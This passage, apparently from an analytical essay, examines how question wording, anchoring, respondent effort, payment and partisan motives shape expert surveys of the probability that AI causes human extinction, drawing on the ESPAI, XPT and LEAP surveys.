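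Because answers cluster at 5% and 10%, the median doubled even though the share of people who answered 10% or more differed by only four points (47% against 51%). If the wording made no difference, groups of 1,321 and 661 people would still differ by four points or more in either direction about one time in eleven by chance, and in the illogical direction about half as often.

Rounding and luck could therefore explain the 2023 result taken alone. It is harder to explain both rounds that way, because the 2022 medians were also 5% and 10%, though the groups then had only 149 and 162 people. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggests either noise or the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a familiar picture. "AI advances cause extinction" is abstract, while "humans can't control the AI" is a story most people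 know. Some respondents may also have read version 2 as asking how bad things would get if humans did lose control, which deserves a higher answer.

Version 3, which limited version 1 to the next 100 years, had the same median of 5%. But 41% of respondents gave 10% or more, against 47% without the time limit, which is the direction a time limit should move estimates. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ninety. So the median rose for a narrower event that should have scored no higher, and did not change when the time limit lowered people's estimates. It is therefore better to compare wordings by the whole spread of answers than by the median alone.

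Answers to version 1 also don't match answers to the overall-impact question, which asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes. The overall-impact question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should, if anything, raise the probability of disaster, and its worst outcome, "extremely bad", covers more than extinction. Yet the mean for that outcome was 9%, compared with about 16% on version 1, and only 38% of respondents gave it 10% or more. The format probably contributes to the gap, because respondents had to take every point they gave to disaster away from another outcome, whereas version 1 asked for a single number. Some respondents may also have counted permanent disempowerment as "on balance bad" and reserved "extremely bad" for extinction.

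The similar medians on all four questions are weaker evidence of a robust finding than Grace suggests, because the questions weren't independent. Everyone gave a figure for "extremely bad" outcomes before reaching a direct question near the end, and people like to be consistent with their earlier answers.

Some changes of wording didn't affect the answers. One was an extra example of AI safety research, about bias in AI systems, which half of the 2023 respondents saw when the survey asked how much society should prioritize such research. That question has five verbal options, from "much less" to "much more". Most AI researchers probably already have a view on it, but many have to make up a probability of extinction on the spot.

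### Questions about dates

The same people who estimated the risk of extinction also answered ESPAI's questions about when AI will reach certain milestones. Those questions have much larger samples, so they are a good measure of how much wording affects these respondents' answers.

ESPAI asked some respondents when machines could outperform people at every task, which it calls high-level machine intelligence, and others when machines could take over every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In the 2023 round, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

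In *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum takes the gap between the two forecasts as evidence that the experts weren't thinking carefully. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, and they point out that the questions also differed in other ways. Only the people given the task question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people given the occupation question first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go. After several minutes thinking about the hardest job to automate, people naturally give a late date. The gap would then be due more to context than to carelessness, but it would still mean that a few preliminary questions can shift a forecast by decades.

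The other comparison varied only whether respondents gave probabilities or years. With fixed years, the organizers named dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and respondents gave the probability that the milestone would be reached by each. With fixed probabilities, the organizers named 10%, 50% and 90%, and respondents gave the number of years it would take to reach each probability. A consistent forecaster would give points on the same curve either way. The organizers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. In 2023, the average curve for machines that can do every task reached 50% after 34 years with fixed years and after 17 years with fixed probabilities.

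The difference between the two question formats is larger than the most widely reported finding of the 2023 survey, that the forecast for the same milestone had moved 13 years earlier since 2022. That trend still holds, because the organizers mixed the two formats in both rounds. The date itself is much less certain, because "2047" is an average of forecasts from two formats that differ by a factor of two. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI round, had already reported framing effects on all its prediction questions and in its pilot studies. The team averaged the two formats because it had no reason to prefer either.

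Not every survey of AI researchers has found this effect. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system with subjective experience will exist. They randomly assigned each person to estimate either the probability by fixed dates or the dates for fixed probabilities. After fitting curves to the answers, they found no significant difference between the two formats (p = 0.88).

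The raw answers are less reassuring because they varied with the question format. Researchers who received fixed dates gave a median probability of 70% by 2100, while those who received fixed probabilities gave 2100 as the year by which they'd be 90% sure. The public's median was 60% by 2100 with fixed dates and 90% by 2075 with fixed probabilities. As in ESPAI, fixed probabilities produced earlier forecasts, at least for high probabilities. Dreksler and colleagues thought the dates might have been earlier because people who had to name a year couldn't answer "never". The same could be true of other surveys that ask for a year.

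Timelines affect the risk figures because most of the figures are for a catastrophe by a set date. Someone who expects machines to overtake people in 2047 has to consider 53 years of danger before 2100, while someone who expects it in 2116 has none to consider. If a few preliminary questions can move an AI researcher from one date to the other, they can presumably also change that researcher's estimate of extinction by 2100, though only version 3 of the ESPAI question had such a deadline.

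### Earlier estimates as anchors

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay near it, even if it's arbitrary. This is called anchoring. The XPT gave its participants background material on AI risk that listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. One reader of the results doubted that the experts' median ended up in the same region by coincidence.

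A list like this can also discourage people from giving higher estimates. One participant, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others saw the 10% estimate from Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a book on existential risk, as the most alarmed position available. The participant suspected they didn't want to look crazier than that.

The list can't by itself explain the disagreement within the tournament, because all participants received the same material, yet the AI experts gave 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%. Superforecasters may be better at ignoring such numbers, as the same reader proposed. ESPAI respondents also gave 5% in 2016 without seeing a list. The list may still have pulled both groups upward, and the superforecasters might have gone even lower without it. FRI couldn't test this because it had no group of participants who never saw the earlier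 estimates.

Almost everyone surveyed today would already have seen estimates that could anchor their answers. An AI researcher who opened a questionnaire in autumn 2026 had probably just read that someone at Anthropic put the probability of a catastrophe at 10%.

### Several outcomes in one question

Different events deserve different probabilities, so a change in the event isn't a framing effect, but it causes similar confusion when people lose track of which event a figure refers to. XPT participants answered separate questions about extinction and about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. For all causes together, by 2100, the experts' median was 6% for extinction and 20% for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was 1% and 9%. The experts' median was six times the superforecasters' for extinction but about twice theirs for catastrophe, so the apparent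 gap between the groups depends on which event is compared.

The XPT defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, a loss of 99.99994% of humanity. A commenter on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), FRI's plan for further research, guessed that many forecasters were picturing a loss of 99% to 99.99%. That would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive and is presumably much more likely. FRI could check this by asking about intermediate thresholds, as the commenter suggested.

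ESPAI's direct questions have the opposite problem, because they ask for one probability covering both extinction and disempowerment. Grace concedes that the two words may bring different causes to mind. A researcher who pictures an engineered plague and one who pictures people slowly handing every decision to machines could both answer 5%, yet they would expect different catastrophes and want different precautions.

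A later FRI project with 22 participants shows how much the outcome and time horizon can change an estimate. Participants skeptical of AI risk gave a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while the concerned group gave 25%. When the question covered a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the skeptics gave 30% and the concerned group gave 40%. The broader set included extinction and also cases where AI causes the population to fall by half or more and human wellbeing to fall sharply. Because FRI changed both the outcomes and the horizon, we can't tell how much each contributed, but a newspaper could truthfully report the skeptics' estimate as either 0.1% or 30%.

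### Does "5%" mean 5%?

The odds experiment raises the possibility that ESPAI respondents who wrote 5% meant a probability thousands of times smaller. Grace's fairly detailed answer to this objection is stronger in some parts than in others.

Grace argues that someone who thought the probability was tiny would be unlikely to enter 5%. A person who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1. Some people surely did, since a quarter of respondents in 2022 gave the extremely bad outcome exactly 0%, and Grace suspects that many of the zeros and ones stand for small fractions of a percent. This rounding wouldn't affect the median, because those answers are below it either way.

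The argument works against rounding, but less well against the possibility, illustrated by Khan's 15%, that a person doesn't start from a tiny number and instead looks for a figure that sounds like "unlikely, but take it seriously". Such a person could naturally write 5%. The public sample did write 5%, then dropped to 1 in 15 million when FRI changed the format.

Grace also argues that if 5% means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% or 50% means. Many respondents gave figures like these, and it would be strange if they were all confused attempts to express something minuscule. This is a strong argument for taking the high answers at face value, and so a good defense of the mean. On the overall-impact question, 38% of respondents gave 10% or more, so they alone contribute at least 3.8 percentage points to the mean of 9%, whatever the others meant.

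The median is less robust. On that question, 42% of respondents answered below 5% and about 20% answered between 5% and 10%. Suppose everyone in the first group privately believed the probability was below 1%. The true median would then be below 1% if about two in five people in the second group believed the same. The assumption about the first group is extreme, and there's no evidence that so many in the second group held that belief, but this scenario requires much less than mass confusion.

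Respondents who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. Grace argues that this counts against the idea that a little perspective on rare events is enough to cut estimates a thousandfold, because people who think a lot about AI risk should already have come across such perspective and lowered their numbers.

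However, people who find a danger plausible spend more time thinking about it, so their worry may have come first. What they read also consists largely of other people's estimates of AI risk, in percent, most of them between 1% and 50%. Even a well-read AI researcher may never have made the comparison Grace has in mind, between extinction and rare events of known probability, such as lightning strikes.

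Evidence from the XPT points the other way, though it measures how well participants predicted one another's forecasts, not how much thought they gave the question. Those who predicted best gave much lower probabilities of extinction from all causes by 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports 0.4% for the best fifth of superforecasters against 7% for the worst fifth, and 1.1% against 32% for experts. People who understand the opposing arguments may end up less worried. The pattern could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Anybody with an unusual view will then predict badly, and on a scale that stops at zero the most unusual views are the high ones. I would not treat either this pattern or the one in ESPAI as a test of the odds effect.

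Finally, Grace says that, as far as she knows, the effect in the public sample has been seen only once, and that even a widespread effect wouldn't prove the low answers more reliable. Both points are fair. But if the answers moved that far and neither version can be called better, we should conclude that respondents have no stable number to report, which is worse for the survey than a correctable bias.

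### What a test on experts would need

An experiment to settle this among AI researchers wouldn't be hard to run, because ESPAI already assigns its questions at random. It would mainly need to fill all four cells of the table above, with each respondent seeing only one combination before answering: percent or "1 in X", with or without examples of rare events. If as many people answered as in 2023, each cell would have about 700 respondents. Because answers about AI risk vary so widely, detecting a twofold drop would probably take several hundred people per cell, but a few dozen would probably be enough to detect a tenfold one.

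The list of examples needs to vary too. If one group's rarest example is 1 in 300,000 and another's is 1 in 100 million, and each group's median follows its own list, then respondents are choosing their answers from the list. Morris describes a method that starts by asking whether the risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning, instead of asking for a number. A commenter suggested starting with the order of magnitude, say between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing the range. Either could serve as a third response format.

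Every respondent should also answer a few questions with known answers, like the one about bee stings, in the same format as the question about AI. Only this part of the experiment could show that one format is better than another, not just different. The evidence would be imperfect because deaths from bee stings have a base rate, unlike an AI catastrophe.

To test the wording of the outcome, a survey would need to ask one group for the probability of extinction alone, another for permanent disempowerment with survivors, and a third for either outcome. If the separate estimates add up to far more than the combined one, the combined question is missing some of the risk that people report when asked about each outcome separately. A further group could see a list of real earlier estimates before answering, while the rest see none. This would measure anchoring, which the XPT's design did not.

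The most informative step would be to show each person, at the end, their answer in the other format next to a few familiar risks, and ask which answer they stand by. Somebody who wrote 5% would see that this is 1 in 20, about five times the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. If most AI researchers then keep their answer, Grace is right and the odds effect is limited to the general public. If they cut it by a factor of a thousand, ESPAI's medians have reflected the response scale rather than what researchers believe. ESPAI's organizers already have volunteers talk through draft questions aloud, and doing the same with a few dozen people who wrote 5% would show what they had in mind.

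## How much thought goes into an answer

A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% may have worked the number out or may have written the first figure that looked reasonable. Survey researchers call the second approach satisficing. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word in the 1950s for choosing an acceptable option instead of looking for the best one, and the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied it to questionnaires in *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991).

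In Krosnick's account, a careful respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgment, and fits that judgment to the answer format. A hurried respondent does all of this badly, and a very hurried one skips the searching and combining and picks an answer that is easy to defend. Krosnick expected these shortcuts to be more common when the question is hard, when the respondent has little practice with such questions, and when motivation is low.

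A question about extinction from AI encourages satisficing (settling for a good-enough answer) in every respect. Respondents have to decide what "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers, they have no past cases to remember, and few of them are used to expressing a vague worry as a percentage. ESPAI's direct question also comes near the end, when people are tired. In the three-term model of an unscored answer, thinking takes effort and brings no benefit unless the respondent privately cares about being right.

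Signs of satisficing include short response times, round numbers and a surplus of 50% answers. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that too many people wrote 50 when they could write any probability. They concluded that many of these people had the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind, meaning "I have no idea". Showing people an explicit scale from 0 to 100% reduced the surplus.

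### Minutes per question

Grace and colleagues don't say how the 2023 median of 16 minutes divides among ESPAI's questions, so the time spent on extinction has to come from arithmetic:

- Each person answered about 6.5 questions on when AI will reach some milestone (17,793 questions from 2,752 people). Each called for three numbers, which makes about 19.
- The overall-impact question took five numbers and the direct extinction question one, which brings the total to about 25.
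- Half the respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios, and about a quarter rated eleven traits of future AI systems. With a few single questions, this adds about ten ratings for the average person.

Thirty-five answers in 16 minutes is an average of about 27 seconds each, including the time to read the instructions and the milestone descriptions, some of which are a paragraph long. A few people may have spent two minutes on the extinction question, but that left them less time for the others.

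LEAP's panelists work much more slowly. Each survey has five or six questions, and panelists explain every forecast in writing (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The experts' explanations averaged 92 words. The times below are medians over the first three waves, which came before the wave on catastrophic risk.

| Survey | Who | Median time | Questions | Time per question |
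|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | AI authors | 16 minutes | About 18, counting each rating as one | Just under 1 minute |
| LEAP, waves 1 to 3 | Public | 29 minutes | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 minutes |
| LEAP, waves 1 to 3 | Experts | 44 minutes | 5 to 6 | 7 to 9 minutes |
| LEAP, waves 1 to 3 | Superforecasters | 90 minutes | 5 to 6 | 15 to 18 minutes |

LEAP's times are lower bounds, because the timer stops when a panelist leaves the page, even to look something up. The comparison still favors LEAP a little, because some of its questions require nine numbers, the forecaster's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for each of three dates. At eight minutes a question, that is about 53 seconds per number, including the time to write the explanation. LEAP's experts therefore spent about twice as long per number as ESPAI's respondents, not nine times as long.

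ESPAI is closer to an ordinary opinion poll. Murphy and colleagues note that the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a large survey of the US public, aims to take ten to fifteen minutes. Forecasting tournaments take much longer. The XPT ran from June to October 2022, and its participants forecast alone before arguing in teams. The tournaments that produced the first superforecasters each lasted most of a year, and forecasters could revise their numbers until a question closed. Participants had time to change their minds, though they didn't spend all those months thinking about the questions.

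The flat fee doesn't explain who takes the most time. Murphy and colleagues pay experts about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, yet the superforecasters spend twice as long. At the median completion times, superforecasters earn about $56 an hour, LEAP's experts $227 and ESPAI's respondents $188. Superforecasters may simply enjoy forecasting, or they may have learned that taking more time gives better results. LEAP also gives prizes for accuracy and good explanations, which could matter more to people who expect to win them.

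### Round numbers and impossible answers

Published summaries of ESPAI show how strongly answers cluster, and not only at the 0% that a quarter of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome in 2022. In 2023 the middle half of the answers to version 1 of the direct question spanned 19 percentage points. The spans were 29 points for version 2 and 19.9 for version 3. People rarely write 4% or 23%, so the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers) are almost certainly these:

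| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (AI advances) | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Version 2 (failure to control AI) | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Version 3 (within 100 years) | 0.1% | 5% | 20% |

On the overall-impact question, Grace and colleagues compare the medians of seven overlapping groups: people in industry, people in academia, graduates from three regions, people who had thought more about the subject, and people who had thought less about it. In all seven, the median is 5% for "extremely bad" and 20% for "neutral". A respondent who split 100% evenly among the five outcomes would also give each one 20%. The medians for the other three outcomes vary by group.

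A rounded answer can still be a careful one. Someone who has thought hard and concluded that the risk is "somewhere between 2% and 10%" will reasonably write 5%. LEAP's experts spent several minutes on each question, and their median estimates of catastrophe by 2050 and 2100 were still 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The only figure that wasn't a whole percentage was their 0.08% for 2030 if progress is slow.

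An answer of 50% is more of a problem because it can mean either "an even chance" or "no idea". This affects the mean most, since every respondent in a hundred who writes 50% adds half a point to it. If eight in a hundred respondents to version 1 had written 50% because they didn't know, they would account for 4 of the mean's 16 points without having estimated the risk. This is less of a problem for the overall-impact question, where respondents have to divide 100% among five outcomes. Only one respondent in ten gave the extremely bad outcome 25% or more.

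A public event at Harvard shows how hard it is to tell whether an answer near 50% means even odds or "I don't know". The organizers asked the audience a slightly changed version 1, with ranges to tick instead of a blank for a number. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap from ESPAI's 5% to a self-selected audience, the changed wording, the ranges, and more than two years of AI progress. Some of the audience surely believed the risk was about even, but the middle range is also the natural choice for people who came to find out what to think.

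About 200 ESPAI respondents gave impossible answers, in which a milestone had a lower probability for a later date than for an earlier one. This is like saying that AI is more likely to have folded laundry by 2033 than by 2043. They did this in 555 answers, about 3% of the total, and made up about 7.5% of those who answered such questions, compared with about 5% in 2022. On other questions, 67 of them also gave probabilities for the three dates that added up to 100%, apparently treating the dates as rival options. The organizers removed these answers. On a question about what had driven AI progress, they also found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that people had misunderstood it.

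These slips give only a minimum estimate of carelessness, because someone who wrote 10%, 30% and 50% for every task without reading the descriptions would pass all the checks. Careless answers to the direct extinction question can't be detected this way, since any number from 0 to 100 is valid. The organizers had to remove only two answers to that question.

### What respondents had thought before

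Half a minute is enough time for someone who already has an opinion, so ESPAI asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace lists the five options, each with an example: "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this"), "a little", "a moderate amount", "a lot" and "a great deal" ("This has been a particular interest of mine").

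Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the topic "a great deal" of thought, and about four in ten chose one of the top two options. The example for "a lot" is "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic", so about six in ten placed themselves below that level. Nearly all of them still gave a probability of extinction or something comparable, although they could have left the direct question blank. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question in the survey answered it.

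Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave answers close to everyone else's. Their median on the direct questions was 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought "a little" or "very little". On the overall-impact question, both groups had a median of 5%.

Grace and colleagues report a much bigger difference, but it is probably a misprint. They write that 71% of the people who had thought more gave the extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought less. If that were true, the first group's median would be above 10%, but the same appendix gives it as 5%. The two groups would also account for about 1,000 of the roughly 1,030 respondents in the whole sample who gave the outcome 10% or more, leaving almost none among the 970 or so people who had thought an amount in between.

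The appendix probably has two figures swapped for people who had thought more, the 71% for extremely bad outcomes and the 41% for extremely good ones. Swapping them back would make the figures for extremely good outcomes 71% among those who had thought more and 68% among those who had thought less. If "above 10%" also means "10% or more", the figures for extremely bad outcomes are consistent too. Among people who had thought more, 41% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought less, and the 38% for the whole sample falls between them. On this reading, the link between prior thought and worry is real but small. That weakens a reply Grace and colleagues make to the odds experiment, in which they cite this appendix as evidence that people who think more about AI risk give clearly higher numbers.

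### A robust figure or a default

Grace uses the flat medians to show that people with a special interest in AI risk didn't create the result, since the median is still 5% without them. This is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers filled the sample. The flat medians also fit the idea that many researchers share a rough sense of the danger, picked up from colleagues and their own work, which extra reflection doesn't change much.

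The same fact also fits the idea that people can answer 5% without thinking. If people who can't remember thinking about a subject give the same figure as everyone else, the figure may come from the response scale. On a scale of whole percentages, 5% sounds sober without sounding dismissive. On the overall-impact question, a respondent with no view can put most of the 100% on the middle outcomes and a little at each end, and 5% is a natural choice for each end.

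Other evidence is mixed. The 2019 survey's median on the overall-impact question was 2%, so that format doesn't always produce 5%. Version 2 got 10%, but its more vivid story may have led people answering quickly to give a higher number. The college graduates in FRI's odds experiment, who had no expertise, at first gave numbers in the same range.

In November 2026, researchers also put ESPAI's version 1, word for word, to 241 AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the results. The models have probably seen ESPAI's own results in their training data, so their answers aren't independent support for 5% or 10%. But they do show that a model can arrive at such a number by summarizing what people have written on the subject, without any new research into the risk. A busy researcher's quick answer may be produced in much the same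 way.

Asking people the same question again helps test whether they have an opinion at all. LEAP did this with a question about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that compares it with earlier technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, and that 74% of forecasts stayed within one level of the first. This is limited evidence of stability, because most expected values lie between about 7 and 9, and one level is a large part of that range. Asking again also can't identify default answers, since someone who writes 5% because it sounds right will probably write 5% again next year.

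In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues tested whether low effort explained why the public expected slower AI progress than experts. They compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in earlier studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other. If past accuracy is a fair proxy for care, this suggests that carelessness made the public's answers noisier without biasing them in one direction. But these questions were about AI progress, where people can draw on trends and news. The possible default answer on extinction would bias responses in one direction.

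### Does pay or time improve a forecast?

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied whether, or how much, pay depended on performance. The most common result was no change in average performance, though higher pay usually made people's results less scattered. Pay improved performance in many tasks where effort makes a difference, such as judging, predicting and remembering. It sometimes hurt performance when people overthought a problem that a simple rule would have solved. Camerer and Hogarth compare effort to labor and knowledge to capital, since extra effort achieves little without the relevant knowledge, just as extra labor produces little without tools.

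This also applies to expert surveys, but AI researchers, despite their expertise in AI, know very little about how civilizations end, and nobody has ever received feedback on a forecast of extinction. Paying them might therefore make their answers more orderly without making them more accurate. It could still change the mean if it mainly removed wild answers.

In *What Motivates Effort?*, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) had nearly 10,000 online workers press two keys in turn for ten minutes. With no payment per point, workers scored 1,521 points on average. Paying one cent per thousand points raised the average by 24%, to 1,883, and paying a hundred times that rate raised it by another 16%, to 2,175. If surveys worked the same way, a small bonus would produce more than half the gain from a much larger one. They may not, because trying harder makes anyone press keys faster but doesn't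 necessarily make them better at estimating the risk of extinction.

DellaVigna and Pope also asked 208 academic experts to predict the results of most of the experiment's variations. *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018) reports that the average of the experts' predictions was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Academic rank and citations didn't predict accuracy. Effort did to some extent, mainly among the non-experts whom DellaVigna and Pope also asked. The accuracy of the average is encouraging for a survey of 2,778 hurried people, since careless errors in different directions cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove the influence of a shared default. If everyone writes 5% because it sounds right, the average is 5% however many people answer.

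Payment can also make answers worse. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested one of the most respected payment rules, the one described earlier for cautious forecasters, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. Participants knew the true probability, so any other report was a mistake or a misguided strategy. When the experimenters explained the payments in full, more than 40% of the reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants reported the truth every time. The errors leaned towards 50%. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters left out the numerical details of the payments.

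For AI surveys this may be the most useful of the experiments. Most respondents put the risk far below 50%, so a pull towards the middle would raise their answers. Organizers who add a bonus for accuracy should probably tell respondents that honest answers pay best, without giving the formula. That advice applies only to questions that resolve soon. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which forecasters paid under proper scoring rules were more accurate than unpaid ones. LEAP uses such rules for its prizes.

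There is less evidence on the effect of extra time. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the gain was larger when the second guess came three weeks later than when it came immediately. People seem to draw on different memories on different days. An expert survey could easily repeat its questions in this way, but its organizers would learn only whether the answers change, because there is no known true probability to compare them with. The later section on structured debate covers whether weeks of argument with opponents change an estimate.

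### How to isolate effort

ESPAI and LEAP differ in time spent answering, pay, written reasons, respondents and the event they ask about, so comparing their results can't show how effort affects the answers. Comparing fast and slow respondents within one survey doesn't help much, because a fast answer can come from someone who doesn't care or from someone who settled the question years ago.

Randomly assigning respondents to four groups would test whether 5% is a robust answer or a default. One group would answer as now. A second would have to spend two minutes on the extinction page, or would get the same question again three days later. A third would earn a bonus for accuracy on a few questions that resolve within months, mixed in with the others to give respondents a reason to concentrate throughout. A fourth would have to write a few sentences of reasons before giving a number. If 5%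 is robust, all four groups should give about the same answers. If it's a default, fewer people should answer 5% in the last three groups, whether the answers move up or down.

Writing out reasons takes more effort, but it may also sway the estimate. Describing how AI could wipe out humanity may make that outcome seem more likely, and explaining why it won't happen may make it seem less likely. The organizers should therefore split the fourth group, asking half first for the strongest reason it could happen and the other half first for the strongest reason against. The gap between the halves would measure how much the choice of reason sways the estimates, and the combined result would come closer to measuring the effect of effort.

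The organizers would also have to count everyone they assigned to a group, including those who quit. Requiring written reasons will drive some people away, probably the least interested, and those who remain would look more thoughtful as a group even if the writing changed nobody's mind.

Detecting a change of ten percentage points in the share of people who answer 10% or more takes about 400 people per group. ESPAI's 2,778 respondents would be enough for all four groups, with the written-reasons group doubled so that each half is large enough. The organizers already ran a small experiment of this kind in 2023, when they piloted the $50 payment by offering it to about 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000. They could check whether the paid respondents also spent longer on the questions and gave fewer impossible answers, using only responses from before everyone else was offered the money.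 The numbers would be small, though, and a flat $50 encourages people to take part more than it encourages them to think carefully.

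## Answers shaped by identity, advocacy and reputation

Researchers who have thought carefully about AI catastrophe may still report a different probability from the one they believe. This is called motivated reporting when it serves an aim, such as loyalty to a group, influence over policy or professional caution. Political scientists and economists have measured it in other kinds of surveys for decades, but surveys of AI risk offer only indirect signs of it.

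### Four reasons for the same answer

Suppose four AI researchers each write 20% for the chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment.

- Sincere disagreement: one has weighed the arguments and believes 20%, although colleagues who weighed the same arguments believe 1%.
- Biased reasoning: one also believes 20%, but her career depends on the danger being real, and she stopped looking for objections early.
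- Expressive responding: one believes 5% and writes 20% because a high number feels like taking the right side.
- Strategic reporting: one believes 5% and writes 20% in the hope that a high average will alarm legislators.

Respondents can also understate their estimates for strategic reasons. A researcher who believes the risk is higher might write 1% to protect the field from a backlash, to avoid embarrassing an employer, or to stay close to what colleagues seem to think.

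The four answers look identical in the survey data. Researchers can distinguish the reasons behind them only by varying the survey conditions and seeing whose answers change.

| Reason for the answer | Does the person believe it? | Would pay for accuracy change it? | Would anonymity change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere disagreement | Yes | No | No |
| Biased reasoning | Yes | Sometimes, if it makes the person look for objections | No |
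| Expressive responding | No | Yes, if the pay outweighs the satisfaction | Perhaps, if the satisfaction comes from being seen |
| Strategic reporting to influence policy | No | Yes, if the pay outweighs the cause | No, since an anonymous answer counts just as much in the average |
| Strategic reporting to protect a reputation | No | Yes, if the pay outweighs the embarrassment | Yes |

### Paying partisans for correct answers

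Most of the evidence that identity shapes survey answers comes from American party politics, because Democrats and Republicans disagree even about facts that anyone can look up. Unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 national survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did.

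Prior, Sood and Khanna (2013), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether partisans believe such answers. They ran experiments inside two national surveys during George W. Bush's presidency, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each person answered five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. In 2004 a random group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008 a third of the participants earned $2 per correct answer, and another third got no money but read that accurate answers were really important to the research. Time limits of 45 to 90 seconds per question made it hard to look anything up.

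Without any incentive, 55% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans gave answers that made the economy look worse than it was. Paying respondents cut the partisan gap roughly in half, and so did simply asking them to be accurate. The difference between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance.

Two further results matter for surveys of experts. First, a cue that makes a factual question political widens the gap and makes it harder to close. Half of the 2008 participants saw questions that mentioned Bush by name, and incentives cut the gap on those questions only from 22 percentage points to 16. When the questions left him out, incentives cut the gap from 16 points to 5. Second, among people with no incentive, the gap was generally wider among those who knew more about politics, while among people with an incentive it was about the same at every level of knowledge. Being well informed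 doesn't protect people from answering as partisans, and it may help them do so.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found effects of a similar size. In their first experiment, participants earned chances to win a gift card for correct answers, and the gap between the parties shrank by a little over half. In the second, small payments for correct answers cut the gap by about 60%. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%.

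A simple model shows why paying for "don't know" helps. Suppose a question has two possible answers and one of them flatters the respondent's party. The respondent thinks the flattering answer has probability q of being right, a correct answer pays x, and the pleasure of giving the flattering one is worth b. The flattering answer then brings qx + b on average, and the other brings (1 − q)x. The respondent picks the flattering one whenever

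b > (1 − 2q)x

Someone who is 90% sure that the flattering answer is wrong will give it only if the pleasure of doing so is worth more than 80% of the prize. Someone who has no idea (q = 50%) will give it however large the prize is, because the other answer is no more likely to win. Paying for accuracy therefore discourages people who know better from giving the flattering answer, but it does little about people who don't know and give their side's usual answer. Many respondents to questions about AI and extinction probably don't know. A researcher who can't choose between 1% and 20% may pick the figure that friends would approve of without feeling dishonest.

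### How much of the gap was pretence

Payment can shrink a gap in people's answers even if they weren't lying before. Prior and colleagues point out that their participants may have known the right answer and withheld it, or may have thought a little harder and corrected a reflexive answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so some of the effect may come from effort that satisficing respondents don't make. Payment can also make people insincere in a new way. A Democrat who distrusts the government's unemployment figure may give it anyway to collect the $2.

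For 2008, Prior and colleagues left out independents and the 40% of Republicans who disapproved of Bush's handling of the economy, because the loyalties of both groups were unclear. The halving therefore applies to people whose loyalties were clear.

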